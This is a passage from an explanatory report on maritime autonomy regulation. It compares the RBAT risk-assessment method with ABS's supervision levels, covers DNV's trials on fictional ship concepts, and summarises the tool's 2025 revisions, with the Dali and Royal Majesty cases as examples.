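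RBAT distinguishes two kinds of human supervision. Under active supervision, a person watches continuously and can step in at any time. Under passive supervision, a person is available and responds when the system prompts them. These roughly match ABS's continuous and as-needed levels, but RBAT has no separate class for periodic checks. The larger difference is that ABS gives the same credit for supervision in every situation, while an RBAT assessment considers whether supervision would prevent the accident in each scenario.

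A safeguard counts only if neither the original failure nor another safeguard already in use undermines it. On a ship like the Dali, an officer at the controls would not be an effective safeguard against a blackout that stopped the steering pumps, even though ABS gives the officer full credit. Passive supervision also fails against an "unannunciated failure", the method's term for one that produces no warning or a misleading one. The Royal Majesty's officers were on watch throughout such a failure.

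The supervisor in RBAT can also be software, as long as it is independent of the agent it supervises. Software supervision suits dangers that develop faster than a person can respond, but allowing it also gives developers a reason to replace human supervisors with a second program. The two programs may fail on the same difficult inputs, as Knight and Leveson's experiment showed. The flag State would still have to apply IMO's rule that a person must be able to take over.

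One of the last steps tests how the risk changes when an operator's attention is divided. One example is two vessels under passive supervision that enter the same phase at once, such as two ferries arriving at their berths. If both need help within a minute, one operator may be an effective safeguard for only one. ABS requires the concept of operations to describe staffing, but its matrix does not include such a test.

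ABS assigns its level early to determine what the applicant must build and test, while RBAT's level describes the risk that remains after the safeguards. A company could use both, with RBAT as the separate risk assessment that ABS requires. A function at ABS's low level might still have a serious remaining risk under RBAT. ABS would expect the company to reduce that risk, and the flag State would have a reason to withhold approval until the company did.

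### Trials and revisions of the tool

To choose ships for testing RBAT, DNV looked at 47 projects on autonomous or remotely operated vessels and technology, using interviews and online information. Suppliers of automation products were the largest group (11 projects), followed by uncrewed surface vessels (eight), small passenger ferries (seven), short-sea cargo ships (six) and research projects (five).

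DNV picked three concepts to stand in for the automation products: a short-sea cargo ship, a small passenger ferry, and a larger ferry for vehicles and passengers. It left out the uncrewed vessels because they are small and simple compared with the ships that governments and classification societies usually regulate. EMSA describes the concepts as fictional, so the trials could show whether analysts can apply the method but not whether its ratings match real accidents. Two of the concepts carry passengers, and IMO's code does not cover passenger ships.

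Before the trials, DNV compared the tool with what the chosen concepts needed and found 16 gaps. It closed some immediately and left the others for the work on the test cases. EMSA later reported that the tool had been adjusted after tests to separate higher risks from lower ones more clearly.

| Feature | 2021 version | 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|
| What determines the risk level | Severity and the effectiveness of safeguards | Severity, the effectiveness of safeguards and exposure |
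| How analysts organise the work | Group functions under each operation in each mission phase | Analyse each function's unsafe conditions once, then choose the phases that matter |
| Name for a planned safe condition | Minimum risk condition | Fallback state |

The second change responds to the size of the task. If the 30 functions in the earlier example each appeared in 10 operations, the 1,440 combinations would become 14,400. Kvinnesland and colleagues also conclude from the tests that analysts can usually deal with hacking and unauthorised access once, under a single security function, instead of repeating them for every function. They recommend treating the jamming or faking of satellite positions separately, under the functions that use those positions.

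DNV developed the method, chose the test concepts and also approves autonomous ships, so trials by other organisations would be stronger evidence. Independent teams could assess the design of a ship that has had a serious accident, without being told which ship it is, to see which hazards they find. A team given the Dali's design should find that a single blackout could disable the steering and the engine at once.
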